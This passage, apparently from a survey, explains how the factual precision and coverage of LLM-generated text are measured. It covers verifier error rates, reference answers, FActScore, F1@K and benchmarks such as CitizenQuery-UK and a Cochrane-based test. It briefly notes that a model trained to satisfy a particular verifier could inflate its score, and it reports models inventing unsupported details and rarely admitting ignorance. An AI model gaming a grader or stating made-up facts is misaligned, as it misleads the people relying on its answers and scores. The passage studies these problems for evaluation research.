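When 60% of the claims are supported, the score is exactly right even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong. Out of 100 claims, the verifier wrongly rejects six and wrongly accepts six, so the errors cancel out. With the same error rates, the score is 7.5 points too high when only 30% of the claims are supported, because there are more unsupported claims to accept by mistake. When 90% are supported, the score is 7.5 points too low because there are more supported claims to reject by mistake.

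An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, as the errors of FActScore's estimator suggested. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two verifiers checked the same 9,226 claims. One found 51% supported and the other 52%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. Let a be the share of supported claims that the verifier wrongly rejects, b the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts, and p the true share of claims that are supported. The score is exact when p = b / (a + b), too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. In the example, a is 0.10 and b is 0.15, so the score is exact when p is 0.6.

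#### Comparing models

If the verifier makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates for every model, the ranking stays correct but the gaps between scores shrink. Models with true scores of 80% and 90% get 75% and 82.5%, so a 10-point gap becomes 7.5 points.

The ranking of models can change if the verifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose a third model has a true score of 76%, but its false claims sound more plausible, so the verifier accepts 35% of them instead of 15%. Its reported score is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.35 × 0.24, or about 77%, which puts it ahead of the model with a true score of 80%. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported advances may come from errors of this kind. A model trained to satisfy a particular verifier could gain in the same way.

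An evaluator can correct the score by measuring the verifier's error rates on a sample of claims labeled by people. In the example, the corrected score is (reported score − 0.15) / 0.75, so a reported 82.5% becomes 90%. The formula comes from a 1978 method for correcting estimates based on imperfect screening tests. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels were enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. Their calculation assumes independent examples, but claims from the same text often share a mistake, so claim-based scores would probably need more labels.

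The correction works poorly with a weak verifier. If the verifier accepts 60% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones, the reported score changes by one point when the true score changes by five, so the correction multiplies any sampling error by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using the same human sample to correct the scores of several models assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for all. That assumption fails for the model whose false claims are plausible.

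#### Using single verdicts

The last column of the table matters more than the total to someone looking for errors in a text. When 90% of the claims are supported, the verifier rejects 17.5 claims out of every 100, and nine of these are supported. As the text gets better, the share of rejections that are false alarms grows, unless the verifier improves too. Amatya and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they audited VeriScore, which was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

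A rejected claim is therefore a reason to look at the evidence again. Deleting every rejected claim from the text in which 90% of claims are supported would remove slightly more supported claims than unsupported ones.

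## How is a generated text compared with a reference text, and what does it leave out?

An evaluator can compare a generated text with a reference text in two directions. Precision is the share of claims in the generated text that the reference supports, and coverage, or recall, is the share of claims in the reference that the generated text conveys.

Suppose a town council's website explains how to renew a resident's parking permit, and a chatbot answers the same question: "You can renew your permit both online and by post, starting 30 days before it expires. You need a recent utility bill and the car's registration document. The fee is £60 a year, which you can pay in instalments. The permit covers two cars but is valid only in the zone printed on it. Renewal takes five working days." A splitter divides the council's page into eight claims and the answer into twelve.

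| Claim on the council's page | Matching claims in the answer |
|---|---|
| Residents can renew both online and by post | You can renew online; you can renew by post |
| Renewal opens 30 days before the permit expires | Renewal opens before the permit expires; it opens 30 days before |
| Applicants need a utility bill and the car's registration document | You need a utility bill; you need the registration document |
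| A permit costs £60 a year | There is a fee; the fee is £60 a year |
| A permit is valid only in the zone printed on it | The permit is valid only in the zone printed on it |
| Residents whose permit has expired must apply as new applicants | – |
| Disabled drivers pay nothing | – |
| The council refunds unused months | – |
| – | You can pay in instalments; the permit covers two cars; renewal takes five working days |

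The page supports nine of the answer's 12 claims, so precision is 0.75. The answer conveys five of the page's eight claims, so coverage is 0.625. Evaluators usually combine the two as F1:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.625 / (0.75 + 0.625) = 0.68.

The answer's nine supported claims convey only five reference claims, partly because the two lists divide information differently. The page's list puts both ways of renewing into one claim, while the answer's list has a claim for each. The answer's claims also overlap, since "there is a fee" adds nothing to "the fee is £60 a year".

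For a search engine, precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents it found. Here the numerators are 9 and 5, so a different splitter can change one score without changing the other. If the splitter cut the answer into claims as large as the page's, five of eight would be supported, and precision would fall to 0.625. If it instead split the page's two compound claims, the answer would convey seven of ten, and coverage would rise to 0.70. For the same two texts, F1 would be 0.63 in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

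### Finding the missing claims

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of measuring coverage. Each sorts the relevant statements in a set of background texts into those the generated text covers and those it misses, then reports the share covered.

In one method, a language model splits the answer and the background texts into statements and discards background statements that matter little to the question. The method then tests which statements entail which others. A background statement counts as covered if some statement in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of others. Statements that entail each other count once, so repetition in the background texts doesn't inflate the total. The number of tests grows quickly, reaching 7,140 for 30 statements in the answer and 60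 in the background texts.

Testing pairs can also miss a reference claim that follows only from several of the answer's claims together. In the parking example, no single claim in the answer entails "Residents can renew both online and by post", but two of them together do. The same is true of the two required documents. A strict pairwise check would therefore find only three of the eight reference claims, for a coverage of 0.375. Dejl and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model split compound statements before comparing claims.

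In another method, a model writes questions that the texts might answer, such as "How much does a permit cost?", answers each one from the chatbot's reply and again from the background texts, and compares the answers. If only the background texts answer "What happens if the permit has expired?", the reply has left that point out. The model reads a whole text to find each answer, and it only has to compare answers to the same question.

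The simplest method is to give a model the question, the background texts and the answer in a single prompt and ask it to list what the answer covers and misses.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods' reliability on two collections of questions whose background texts contradict each other. Each answer was known to reflect only some of those texts, so a good method should detect what the answer leaves out. The pairwise entailment method came last with all five language models they tried. In a check by hand of 50 results per method, 88% of the single prompt's outputs were fully correct, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the pairwise method. The single prompt probably benefited from producing less detailed lists, which have fewer places for a mistake.

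The single prompt's average performance also varied more across the five models, with a standard deviation of 0.044 against 0.009 for the question method. With long background texts, the single prompt sometimes missed points that were paraphrased in the answer.

Two methods can also give the same answers quite different scores. Dejl and colleagues had models answer 500 questions from the Reddit forum r/explainlikeimfive, with three web texts as background for each. The open model gpt-oss-120b covered 83% of the relevant content according to the single prompt but 71% according to the question method, probably because the questions divided the content more finely. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 73% and 66%. Both methods put the same model first and the same model last, so they can support a ranking more easily than a statement such as "this answer covers 83% of what matters".

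### What each kind of reference favours

VeriScore's F1@K needs no reference, but it can't identify which facts are missing. Identifying them requires deciding what the answer should contain, and that depends largely on where the reference comes from.

An expert or official answer contains what a knowledgeable person thought worth including. But people choose differently, so the pyramid method combined several human summaries. If the reference is a single expert answer, a generated text loses credit for omitting the writer's asides and gets none for including points the writer took for granted and left out.

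Where no human answer exists, an evaluator can pool the answers of several models. FactRBench, the benchmark Liu and colleagues published with VeriFact, uses both human and pooled references. For 649 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote an answer. VeriFact extracted and checked the claims in all four answers, and the supported claims became the reference. For another 447 questions, taken from Reddit forums such as r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, the reference consists of claims from at least two popular human answers. Liu and colleagues removed prompts like "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", for which no list of required facts could be complete.

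Twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, covered 52% to 77% of the pooled references but only 13% to 18% of the human ones. Their precision was only slightly lower on the Reddit questions in most cases, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a large drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of what people write.

Pooling also favours the models that contributed claims, and Liu and colleagues mark those models' scores as possibly inflated. The four contributors took the top four places on the pooled references, but came first, fifth, seventh and ninth of twelve on the human ones. Llama 3.1 405B covered 10 points more than the smaller Llama 3.1 70B when its own claims were in the pool, and slightly less when they weren't. The two sets use different questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but the pattern is consistent with contributors having an advantage.

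The other models are also judged against what these four tend to include. If all four omit an important exception, no model can lose coverage for leaving it out. A detail that only one of them includes counts as much as a point included by all four, whereas the pyramid method would give it a quarter of the weight.

Even an imperfect reference can show that an answer leaves out important information. One user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, which was true at the time, but gave no reason. Every claim passed, so precision was 100%, but coverage was 34%. The reply omitted reasons found in the pooled reference, including the concern that an official language could exclude immigrants and political resistance on civil rights grounds.

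Retrieved documents can provide a reference for almost any question. They also contain a lot of irrelevant material, so the result depends on the search tool and on a filter for relevance. Dejl and colleagues warn that if a document contains misinformation, a model's coverage score falls when it leaves that misinformation out.

### A complete record of the facts

For a few subjects, a database can list every fact that a good answer should contain. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) built such a database from Formula 1 timing data. Models received the race data and explained decisions made during races, and a program compared their claims with the database. One common decision is the undercut, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on the fresh set. For each undercut, the database lists the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether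 it worked and how much time it gained.

Six general-purpose models explained a sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are the results for Portuguese:

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.4 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
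| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.3 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

The paper's headline result is that Grok ranks first by precision and last by F1, while Claude ranks last by precision and first by F1. This full reversal occurs only in Portuguese, and even there Grok's F1 is within 0.04 of four other models'. In English, Claude ranks first by precision and second by F1, as Grok does in Spanish. The two rankings still differ in every language, and in Spanish, as in Portuguese, the least precise model has the highest F1.

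A comparison of Grok with itself makes the point more clearly than the rankings do. Between Spanish and Portuguese, its answers shrank from 6.8 claims to 4.3 and its coverage fell from 0.71 to 0.46. Its precision hardly moved, from 0.90 to 0.89. Someone who looked only at precision would conclude that Grok did equally well in both languages, although its Portuguese answers left out more than half of the relevant facts. (The English figures are harder to compare, because a content filter blocked about a third of the English prompts for Grok and DeepSeek.)

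Santillana repeated the test with weather records, which contain only a few facts each. Grok was the most precise of five models in all three languages, but it conveyed only about half of the facts. DeepSeek was the least precise in English and Spanish but had the highest F1 in both.

To test whether the models omitted facts only because nobody had asked for them, Santillana used an English prompt that told five of the models to state every fact the race data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Two models improved, but Grok's coverage dropped from 0.84 to 0.27 while its precision stayed at 0.88. Santillana concludes that the wording of the prompt does not cause low coverage. However, such a large drop after a request for more facts raises doubts about the measurement. Santillana reports elsewhere in the paper that failed calls to the claim extractor could silently count as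 zero and lower coverage, and that such failures had reversed a ranking until a second round of scoring. Such failures might well lower coverage without changing precision.

A short answer can have high coverage. Santillana also trained several small open models on explanations that a program had written from the record using fixed templates. On the English prompts, these models covered about 97% of the facts with 5.6 claims per answer, while Claude covered far fewer with 8.2. The small models had learned which facts the record lists and how to state them. An explanation of a race decision that simply recites the database would score best on this measure, but readers may prefer a different one.

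The record is complete only for the types of fact it contains. Santillana's program extracts claims about things like pit stops, tyres, positions and time gained, and ignores everything else. One model had to explain how a driver held off a pursuer for two laps to protect a teammate, whom the data did not name. The model called the teammate Verstappen and said the move had affected the championship. It could not have learned either from the data, but it still got a perfect score for precision. Causes and motives are often the most interesting part of an explanation, but they can't be confirmed from this record or counted as missing when a text omits them.

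### Weighting the omissions

Ordinary coverage gives the three missing claims in the parking example the same weight, although they are not equally serious. A resident whose permit has expired could follow the chatbot's instructions and have the renewal rejected, while few people need to know about refunds.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give each reference fact a weight. A language model rates how relevant the fact is to the question and how salient it is, meaning how central to the topic, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns each rating into a number between 0 and 1. The importance of fact k is then

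imp(k) = α × relevance(k) + β × salience(k),

where α and β set the balance between the two, and both equal 1 in the combined version. Weighted coverage is

(sum of imp(k) over the covered facts) / (sum of imp(k) over all reference facts).

Suppose the five claims the chatbot covered each get a 5 on both scales, for an importance of 2, and the three it missed each get a 3, for an importance of 1. Weighted coverage is 10/13, or 0.77, compared with 0.625 without weights. If the covered claims got the 3s and the missed claims got the 5s, weighted coverage would be 5/11, or 0.45. A claim rated 1 on both scales has no weight.

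The relevance and salience ratings probably overlap. The paper describes salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but the rating model's prompt defines it as importance "for answering the query among all the sentences provided", which is close to relevance.

The reference facts came from retrieved documents, mostly Wikipedia for biographies and Google results for other questions. Jafari and colleagues tested six older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two versions of Llama 3.1, on three sets of prompts. LongFact contains prompts for detailed answers on 38 topics, and LongForm contains prompts that a language model wrote to fit existing web texts. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models, without importance weights.

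| Prompts | Reference facts per prompt | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

The precision of 6% to 14% for biographies does not measure the share of claims that are true. The prompts cover the same 183 people as the human study of FActScore, where much older systems scored between 42% and 72%. GPT-4o-mini scores 13.3% here, compared with 64.7% for the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues checked.

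Most of the difference must come from the evidence. A claim counts as supported only if the retrieved text supports it, and that text yielded about 11 facts for an average biography. The models' biographies contained 28 to 38 claims. If each of the 11 facts had matched one claim and no other claim had been supported, precision would have been between 30% and 40%. But the evidence supported only about four of the 28 or so claims in a typical GPT-4o-mini biography, and the biography conveyed only about one of the 11 reference facts. "Not supported" was the most common verdict for every model on every set of prompts, well ahead of "contradicted".

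The instructions for writing the reference may have reduced the overlap further. The model had to choose facts that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic" and avoid general statements. A short biography usually opens with the person's nationality and profession, which these instructions would tend to exclude.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on coverage, which holds for all six models on the biographies and on LongForm. On LongFact, however, three of the six had higher coverage than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, covered 42.6% of the reference facts with a precision of 38.6%, the best of the six. (The paper's text reports that it had the lowest precision and an F1 of 44.4%, but the tables give an F1 of 36.8%.) Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote by far the most claims per reference fact, had the highest coverage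 (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%).

Jafari and colleagues calculate F1 for each response and then average, so some F1 scores in the tables are lower than both average precision and average coverage. On biographies, Llama 3.1 8B has an average precision of 8.0%, an average coverage of 5.0% and an F1 of 4.0%. A biography with some supported claims but none of the reference facts gets an F1 of zero, even though it raises average precision.

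The models covered a larger share of the reference when it contained only the most important facts. They were fairly good at including the one or two facts that mattered most, but much worse at covering everything relevant. Unweighted coverage therefore understates how well they serve a reader with a simple question.

It is harder to say whether the weights are right. Jafari and colleagues favour combining relevance and salience partly because this gave the most consistent coverage across models and prompts. But a weighting could raise coverage just by favouring facts that models tend to mention. A better test would be to ask readers which omissions they would mind.

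### AI conclusions against Cochrane reviews

Cochrane reviews are a demanding source of expert references. Each one gathers the studies on a medical question, judges their quality and ends with a short conclusion that doctors and health authorities use. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned the objectives of more than 9,000 reviews into questions and used each review's "Authors' Conclusions" section as the reference. For the main comparison, they chose 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended. A filter kept the reviews out of the models' search results, so the models had to work from the underlying studies.

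For precision, a generated claim passes if any part of the review supports it, while coverage counts only the facts in the authors' conclusions, about 10 or 11 per review. The precision rule sensibly avoids penalizing a true detail that the authors reported in their results but left out of their conclusions. However, the automatic judge sees only the abstract and the plain-language summary, because many full reviews are behind a paywall, so a detail that appears only in the full text would still fail.

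Contradictions cost extra. The formula is

precision = (share of claims supported) × (1 − share of claims contradicted),

so a conclusion with 50% of its claims supported and 20% contradicted scores 0.40.

| System | Claims per conclusion | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| o3-deep-research | 30 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
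| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.1 covered the most, making about five claims for every reference fact, but still missed 59% of the reference. Newer models have improved on this. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven of them on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol reached a precision of 0.44, a coverage of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.41. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest coverage, 0.48, but the lowest precision, 0.26.

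Finding the review improves scores, but less than one might expect. Without the filter, o3-deep-research's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.51. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians that also had access to the reviews, reached 0.52 and conveyed just over half of the reference facts. About half of its conclusions contradicted the review at least once. Common faults across the systems included reversing a treatment's effect, misjudging the quality of the evidence, and giving a broad verdict where the review had separate findings for different outcomes. A broad verdict lowers coverage even if it is true, because "the treatment helps" doesn't entail that it reduces pain but has little effect on mobility.

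Deciding whether a conclusion conveys a reference fact takes judgement. One reference fact was that extra physical rehabilitation, added to the usual programme after a stroke, may bring further benefits. The generated conclusion said that higher doses and intensities of therapy generally gave better results in the later phases of recovery. One doctor marked the fact as covered. Another doctor and the automatic judge marked it as not covered, because the text never mentioned adding anything to usual care.

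Overall, two doctors agreed on 83% of such coverage decisions but only 69% of the decisions about precision, which required them to read a whole review and choose among three labels. The automatic judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. The published rates imply that, compared with the labels the doctors settled on with a third colleague, the judge missed nine of the 45 covered facts and wrongly credited two of the 68 others. Correcting for these error rates would raise o3-deep-research's coverage from 0.34 to about 0.41. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but the models probably omit somewhat less than the scores suggest.

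To find out what score a perfect answer would get, Jung and colleagues submitted the review authors' own conclusions for 100 of the reviews as if a model had written them. The F1 was 0.95, so the splitting and judging steps lose little when the wording matches. They call this an upper bound, not a human baseline. A second team of experts working independently from the same studies would probably stress some different findings and score lower. Until someone measures how much lower, it is hard to know how much of the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.41 and the review authors' 0.95 comes from worse conclusions and how much from different choices about what to include.

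## What do claim counts reveal about verbosity?

Factual precision does not show how much information a text contains. When Min and colleagues scored twelve models in 2023, GPT-4 made an average of 61 claims per biography and Alpaca 65B made 17, while biographies written by people contained 29. Models with almost the same precision could therefore give readers very different amounts of information, as these pairs from the study show:

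| Model | Precision | Claims per biography | Supported (approx.) | Unsupported (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 60.8 | 44 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 37.0 | 26 | 11 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 16.6 | 8 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6% | 50.9 | 24 | 27 |

The last two columns are precision multiplied by the average number of claims, so they are approximate. Vicuna produced about three times as many supported claims as Alpaca and about three times as many unsupported ones. Vicuna declined to answer for 23% of the people, while Alpaca never declined, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of people.

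### A penalty for very short answers

The FActScore software that Min (2023) released multiplies each response's precision by a length penalty. For a response with n claims, the penalty is

1 if n > γ, and exp(1 − γ/n) if n ≤ γ,

where γ is 10 unless the user changes it. A response with eight claims keeps 78% of its score, one with five keeps 37%, and one with two keeps less than 2%. According to the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, the penalty resembles the one in BLEU, a measure of translation quality that also marks down outputs that are too short.

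Min estimates that ten claims correspond to about two sentences, and expects the penalty to leave rankings unchanged unless a system consistently writes very short responses. Because the threshold is a number of claims, whether a response reaches it depends on the splitter. If one splitter finds 12 claims in a biography and another finds eight, only the second count triggers the penalty. Refusals can trigger it too, because the software doesn't detect them by default. An apology that yields two claims would enter the average with a score close to zero. Setting γ to 0 turns the penalty off, and the software also reports the score without it.

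Above ten claims the penalty has no effect, so it treats a biography with 11 claims and one with 60 in the same way.

### How F1@K works

F1@K, which Wei et al. (2024) introduced with SAFE, sets a higher target. Let T be the number of claims in a response, S the number that are supported, and K the number of supported claims that a good response should reach. Then

P = S/T, R = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

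with a score of 0 if no claim is supported. Substituting the first two expressions into the third gives a simpler form:

F1@K = 2S / (T + K) if S ≤ K, and 2S / (T + S) if S > K.

The table applies this to four responses with K = 20.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
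| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The response with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores the same as one half its length because only precision affects the score once a response reaches the target K. A reader who wanted a short answer would not consider the two equal, and the longer one also contains twice as many unsupported claims. The other two responses both score 0.67, although one is short and entirely correct and the other is long and half wrong.

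Below the target, F1@K rewards adding even doubtful claims. Another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score, which for the response with ten correct claims means a chance above one in three. Beyond the target, the chance must exceed roughly the response's current precision.

F1@K penalizes answers that are accurate only because they contain almost no claims. One of the trained models that Amatya and colleagues tested averaged 0.6 claims per biography. It had the highest precision of the six models (37.4%) but the lowest F1@K, because its recall was 0.019. On general questions it averaged 0.1 claims per answer. Its precision there was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78.1% when the team excluded them.

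The R in the formula counts supported claims regardless of their subject, so it does not measure coverage in the sense of the previous section. An answer with 20 supported claims about a politician's schooldays reaches the target just as well as one with 20 about the whole career. In the parking example, the council's page has eight claims. Setting K = 8 would give the chatbot's answer full recall because it has nine supported claims, even though it conveyed only five of the page's eight.

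*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this problem in a task where the model must include every claim in a supplied list. It sets K to the length of the list and counts how many different listed claims appear in the output, so repeating a claim does not raise the count. This measures true coverage, but it requires a list of what the text should contain.

### How evaluators choose K

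K originally stood for a reader's preference: the number of supported facts beyond which more would no longer matter. A preference has no correct value, so evaluators can state the K they want. In practice, they usually derive it from the responses they are testing.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracted from all models' responses in a domain, so each model's recall depends on how much the other models write. K ranged from 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online to 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact. They acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and that a brief, direct answer loses points if the other models add background material. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per response and averaged 56.0 across six domains, while the November version wrote about nine and averaged 43.5. They attribute the lower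 score to the shorter responses.

The choice of K can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model's answer contains ten claims, all supported, and another's contains 40, of which 24 are supported. With K = 10, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.75. With K = 30, they score 0.50 and 0.69. Adding a few verbose models to the comparison could move K from one value towards the other, even though neither answer has changed. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. They therefore fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general questions.

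Papers that report F1@K do not always define K the same way. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than all extracted claims, which lowers the target. If half of a response's 26 claims are supported, its F1@K is 0.50 with K = 26 and 0.67 with K = 13. *ElementCheck* bases K on human-annotated claims when it scores SAFE and VeriScore, but on the number of verifiable sentences when it scores its own method, which works sentence by sentence. Scores from different papers are comparable only if K, the unit and the splitter all match.

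*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) doesn't use K, which it calls a "semi-arbitrary constant", and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. It measures helpfulness separately to detect answers that are correct but irrelevant. Ranking responses is harder with two numbers than with one, but the two numbers would distinguish the response with 20 supported claims from the one with 40.

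Wan and colleagues object both to taking K from the tested responses and to what they call the score's "verbosity blindspot". In the variant they use for FaStFact, recall becomes

R = 2 / (1 + exp(γ|S − K′|)),

where this γ is a scaling constant unrelated to the one in FActScore's penalty. R equals 1 when S matches K′ and falls equally on either side. However, K′ is the number of claims that annotators found in the particular response under test. If an answer to a simple question contains 100 true claims, K′ is 100 and the answer gets full recall. The new formula penalises an extractor that finds too many claims, and it makes each false claim lower recall as well as precision, but it doesn't penalise a long answer. For that, K′ would have to come from the question or from a reference answer.

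### CitizenQuery-UK

CitizenQuery-UK takes K from a reference answer. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots answer questions about British government services, such as benefits, taxes and immigration. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had Qwen 2.5 72B write questions and reference answers from them. The questions are written like online forum posts by imaginary people of different ages, incomes, regions and levels of education. This produced 22,066 question–answer pairs. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs twice.

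The team compared each response with the reference answer instead of the whole gov.uk page. Some rules on a page apply only to certain readers, such as people under 18 or people who are not British citizens. With the reference answer, the verifier doesn't have to determine which rules apply. However, a correct detail from the page counts as unsupported if Qwen left it out of the reference.

Llama 3.1 8B split both texts, using code adapted from SAFE, and then checked each claim in the response against the reference claims. K is the number of claims in the reference. Majithia and colleagues define verbosity as

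ΔK = claims in the response − claims in the reference.

A small classifier first removed responses that declined to answer. It did not count disclaimers or recommendations to consult an expert as refusals.

The team tested 11 models, most of them on 7,355 questions and the four from OpenAI's ChatGPT range on 500. Each model answered the questions once without examples and once after seeing three sample questions with answers.

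| Model | Mean F1@K | ΔK | Declined | Mean F1@K with examples | ΔK with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | +16.6 | 0.4% | 0.863 | +15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | +6.7 | 0.2% | 0.840 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | +8.4 | 0.7% | 0.797 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | +6.6 | 0.0% | 0.860 | +7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | +5.4 | 0.8% | 0.803 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | +14.2 | 0.2% | 0.820 | +12.5 |
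| o3 | 0.810 | +14.0 | 0.2% | 0.780 | +15.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.797 | +11.8 | 0.2% | 0.754 | +10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.787 | +7.5 | 0.6% | 0.800 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.786 | +8.5 | 0.4% | 0.797 | +8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | +5.7 | 1.4% | 0.799 | +7.5 |

Every model made more claims than the reference. Without examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the highest score and the largest surplus, but Llama 3.3 70B scored nearly as well with less than half the surplus. Llama 3.1 8B may have benefited from judging its own answers.

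Refusals were so rare that most could be errors by the classifier, which wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150 (0.67%). Without examples, only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly higher than that. Majithia and colleagues see this reluctance to admit ignorance as a risk, because the models answered almost every question, but not always well. GPT-5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.33. It would have roughly these figures if about 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.95. Someone asking about a visa could not easily tell which kind of answer they had received.

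The three examples reduced verbosity for six models, and five of these also scored lower. Four others made more claims and scored higher, while o3 made more claims but scored lower. (The paper's text names GPT-5.2 as this exception, but its tables show o3.) Majithia and colleagues suggest that when models are pushed to give less information, they also give less that gov.uk supports. This may be true of Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell by 0.045. But with 500 questions and a standard deviation of about 0.32, a mean score has a standard error of about 0.014, so the gains of about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance.

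#### Do the scores fit the surpluses?

Majithia and colleagues adopt F1@K because it penalises redundancy and excessive verbosity, but they introduce ΔK because F1@K disregards claims beyond K. The formula fits the second description. An unsupported extra claim lowers precision, but a supported one does not lower the score, and an answer that repeated one correct claim K times would score 1.

The high scores are also hard to reconcile with such large surpluses. Recall can't exceed 1, so an F1@K of 0.92, Claude Haiku's median without examples, requires a precision of at least 0.86. The reference answers average 499 characters, or about 80 words, which might yield 20 claims. A typical Claude answer would then contain about 37 claims, and the verifier would have accepted at least 31 of them as supported by a reference containing only 20. The mismatch is even greater if the references yield fewer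 claims.

Repetition or finer splitting of the longer answers could account for some of this. Majithia and colleagues noticed tables and repeated information in Claude's longest answers, along with loosely related material that a short reference should not support. Llama 3.1 8B may also have accepted claims that the reference doesn't contain, which would make the F1@K scores too high. Majithia and colleagues report that the verifier agreed closely with people on a sample of outputs, but they give no error rate.

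### Does oversplitting cancel out?

When Majithia and colleagues checked the splitting by hand, the software generally produced two or three more claims than people did. They argue that this doesn't bias the results because the same software splits both the reference and the response, so the effects cancel out. Whether the effects do cancel out depends on how the extra claims arise.

| How the software splits | Reference | Response | Difference | Ratio |
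|---|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 8 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Two extra claims in each text | 10 | 22 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 25% more claims in each text | 10 | 25 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 25% more in the reference, 50% more in the response | 10 | 30 | 20 | 3.0 |

A constant surplus distorts the ratio but cancels out in the difference, while a proportional surplus distorts the difference but cancels out in the ratio. A proportional surplus seems more realistic, because SAFE's code splits one sentence at a time and so has more chances to split too finely in a text with more sentences. If so, ΔK exaggerates the verbosity of the longest answers most. ΔK also depends on the splitter. Wanner and colleagues compared five prompts, which produced between 20 and 44 claims from the same biographies, so one splitter might give twice the surplus that another does.

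Neither measure is reliable if the two texts differ in style, as they do here. Qwen wrote the references in the plain, concise style of gov.uk, whereas some of the chatbots used tables and repeated themselves. A splitter may extract one claim from a compact sentence and several overlapping claims from a table with the same content, so using the same splitter on both texts doesn't make its errors the same size.

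Counting errors can be as large as the surpluses. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, annotators settled on an average of about 18 claims per response. SAFE's count differed from theirs by an average of 14.3 claims, VeriScore's by 7.3 and FaStFact's by 3.4, though the annotators had started from FaStFact's output.

A ratio can also mislead when the reference is short, because a few extra claims are enough to make it high. An answer with five claims and a reference with one give a ratio of 5, as do an answer with 50 and a reference with ten, but the first answer has only four extra claims and the second has 40. Publishing both counts lets readers calculate the ratio or the difference.

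### Claims per reference fact

Jafari and colleagues define ρ as the average number of claims in a model's responses divided by the average number of reference facts. They use it to tell whether a model conveys more of the reference by writing more or by choosing its content better.

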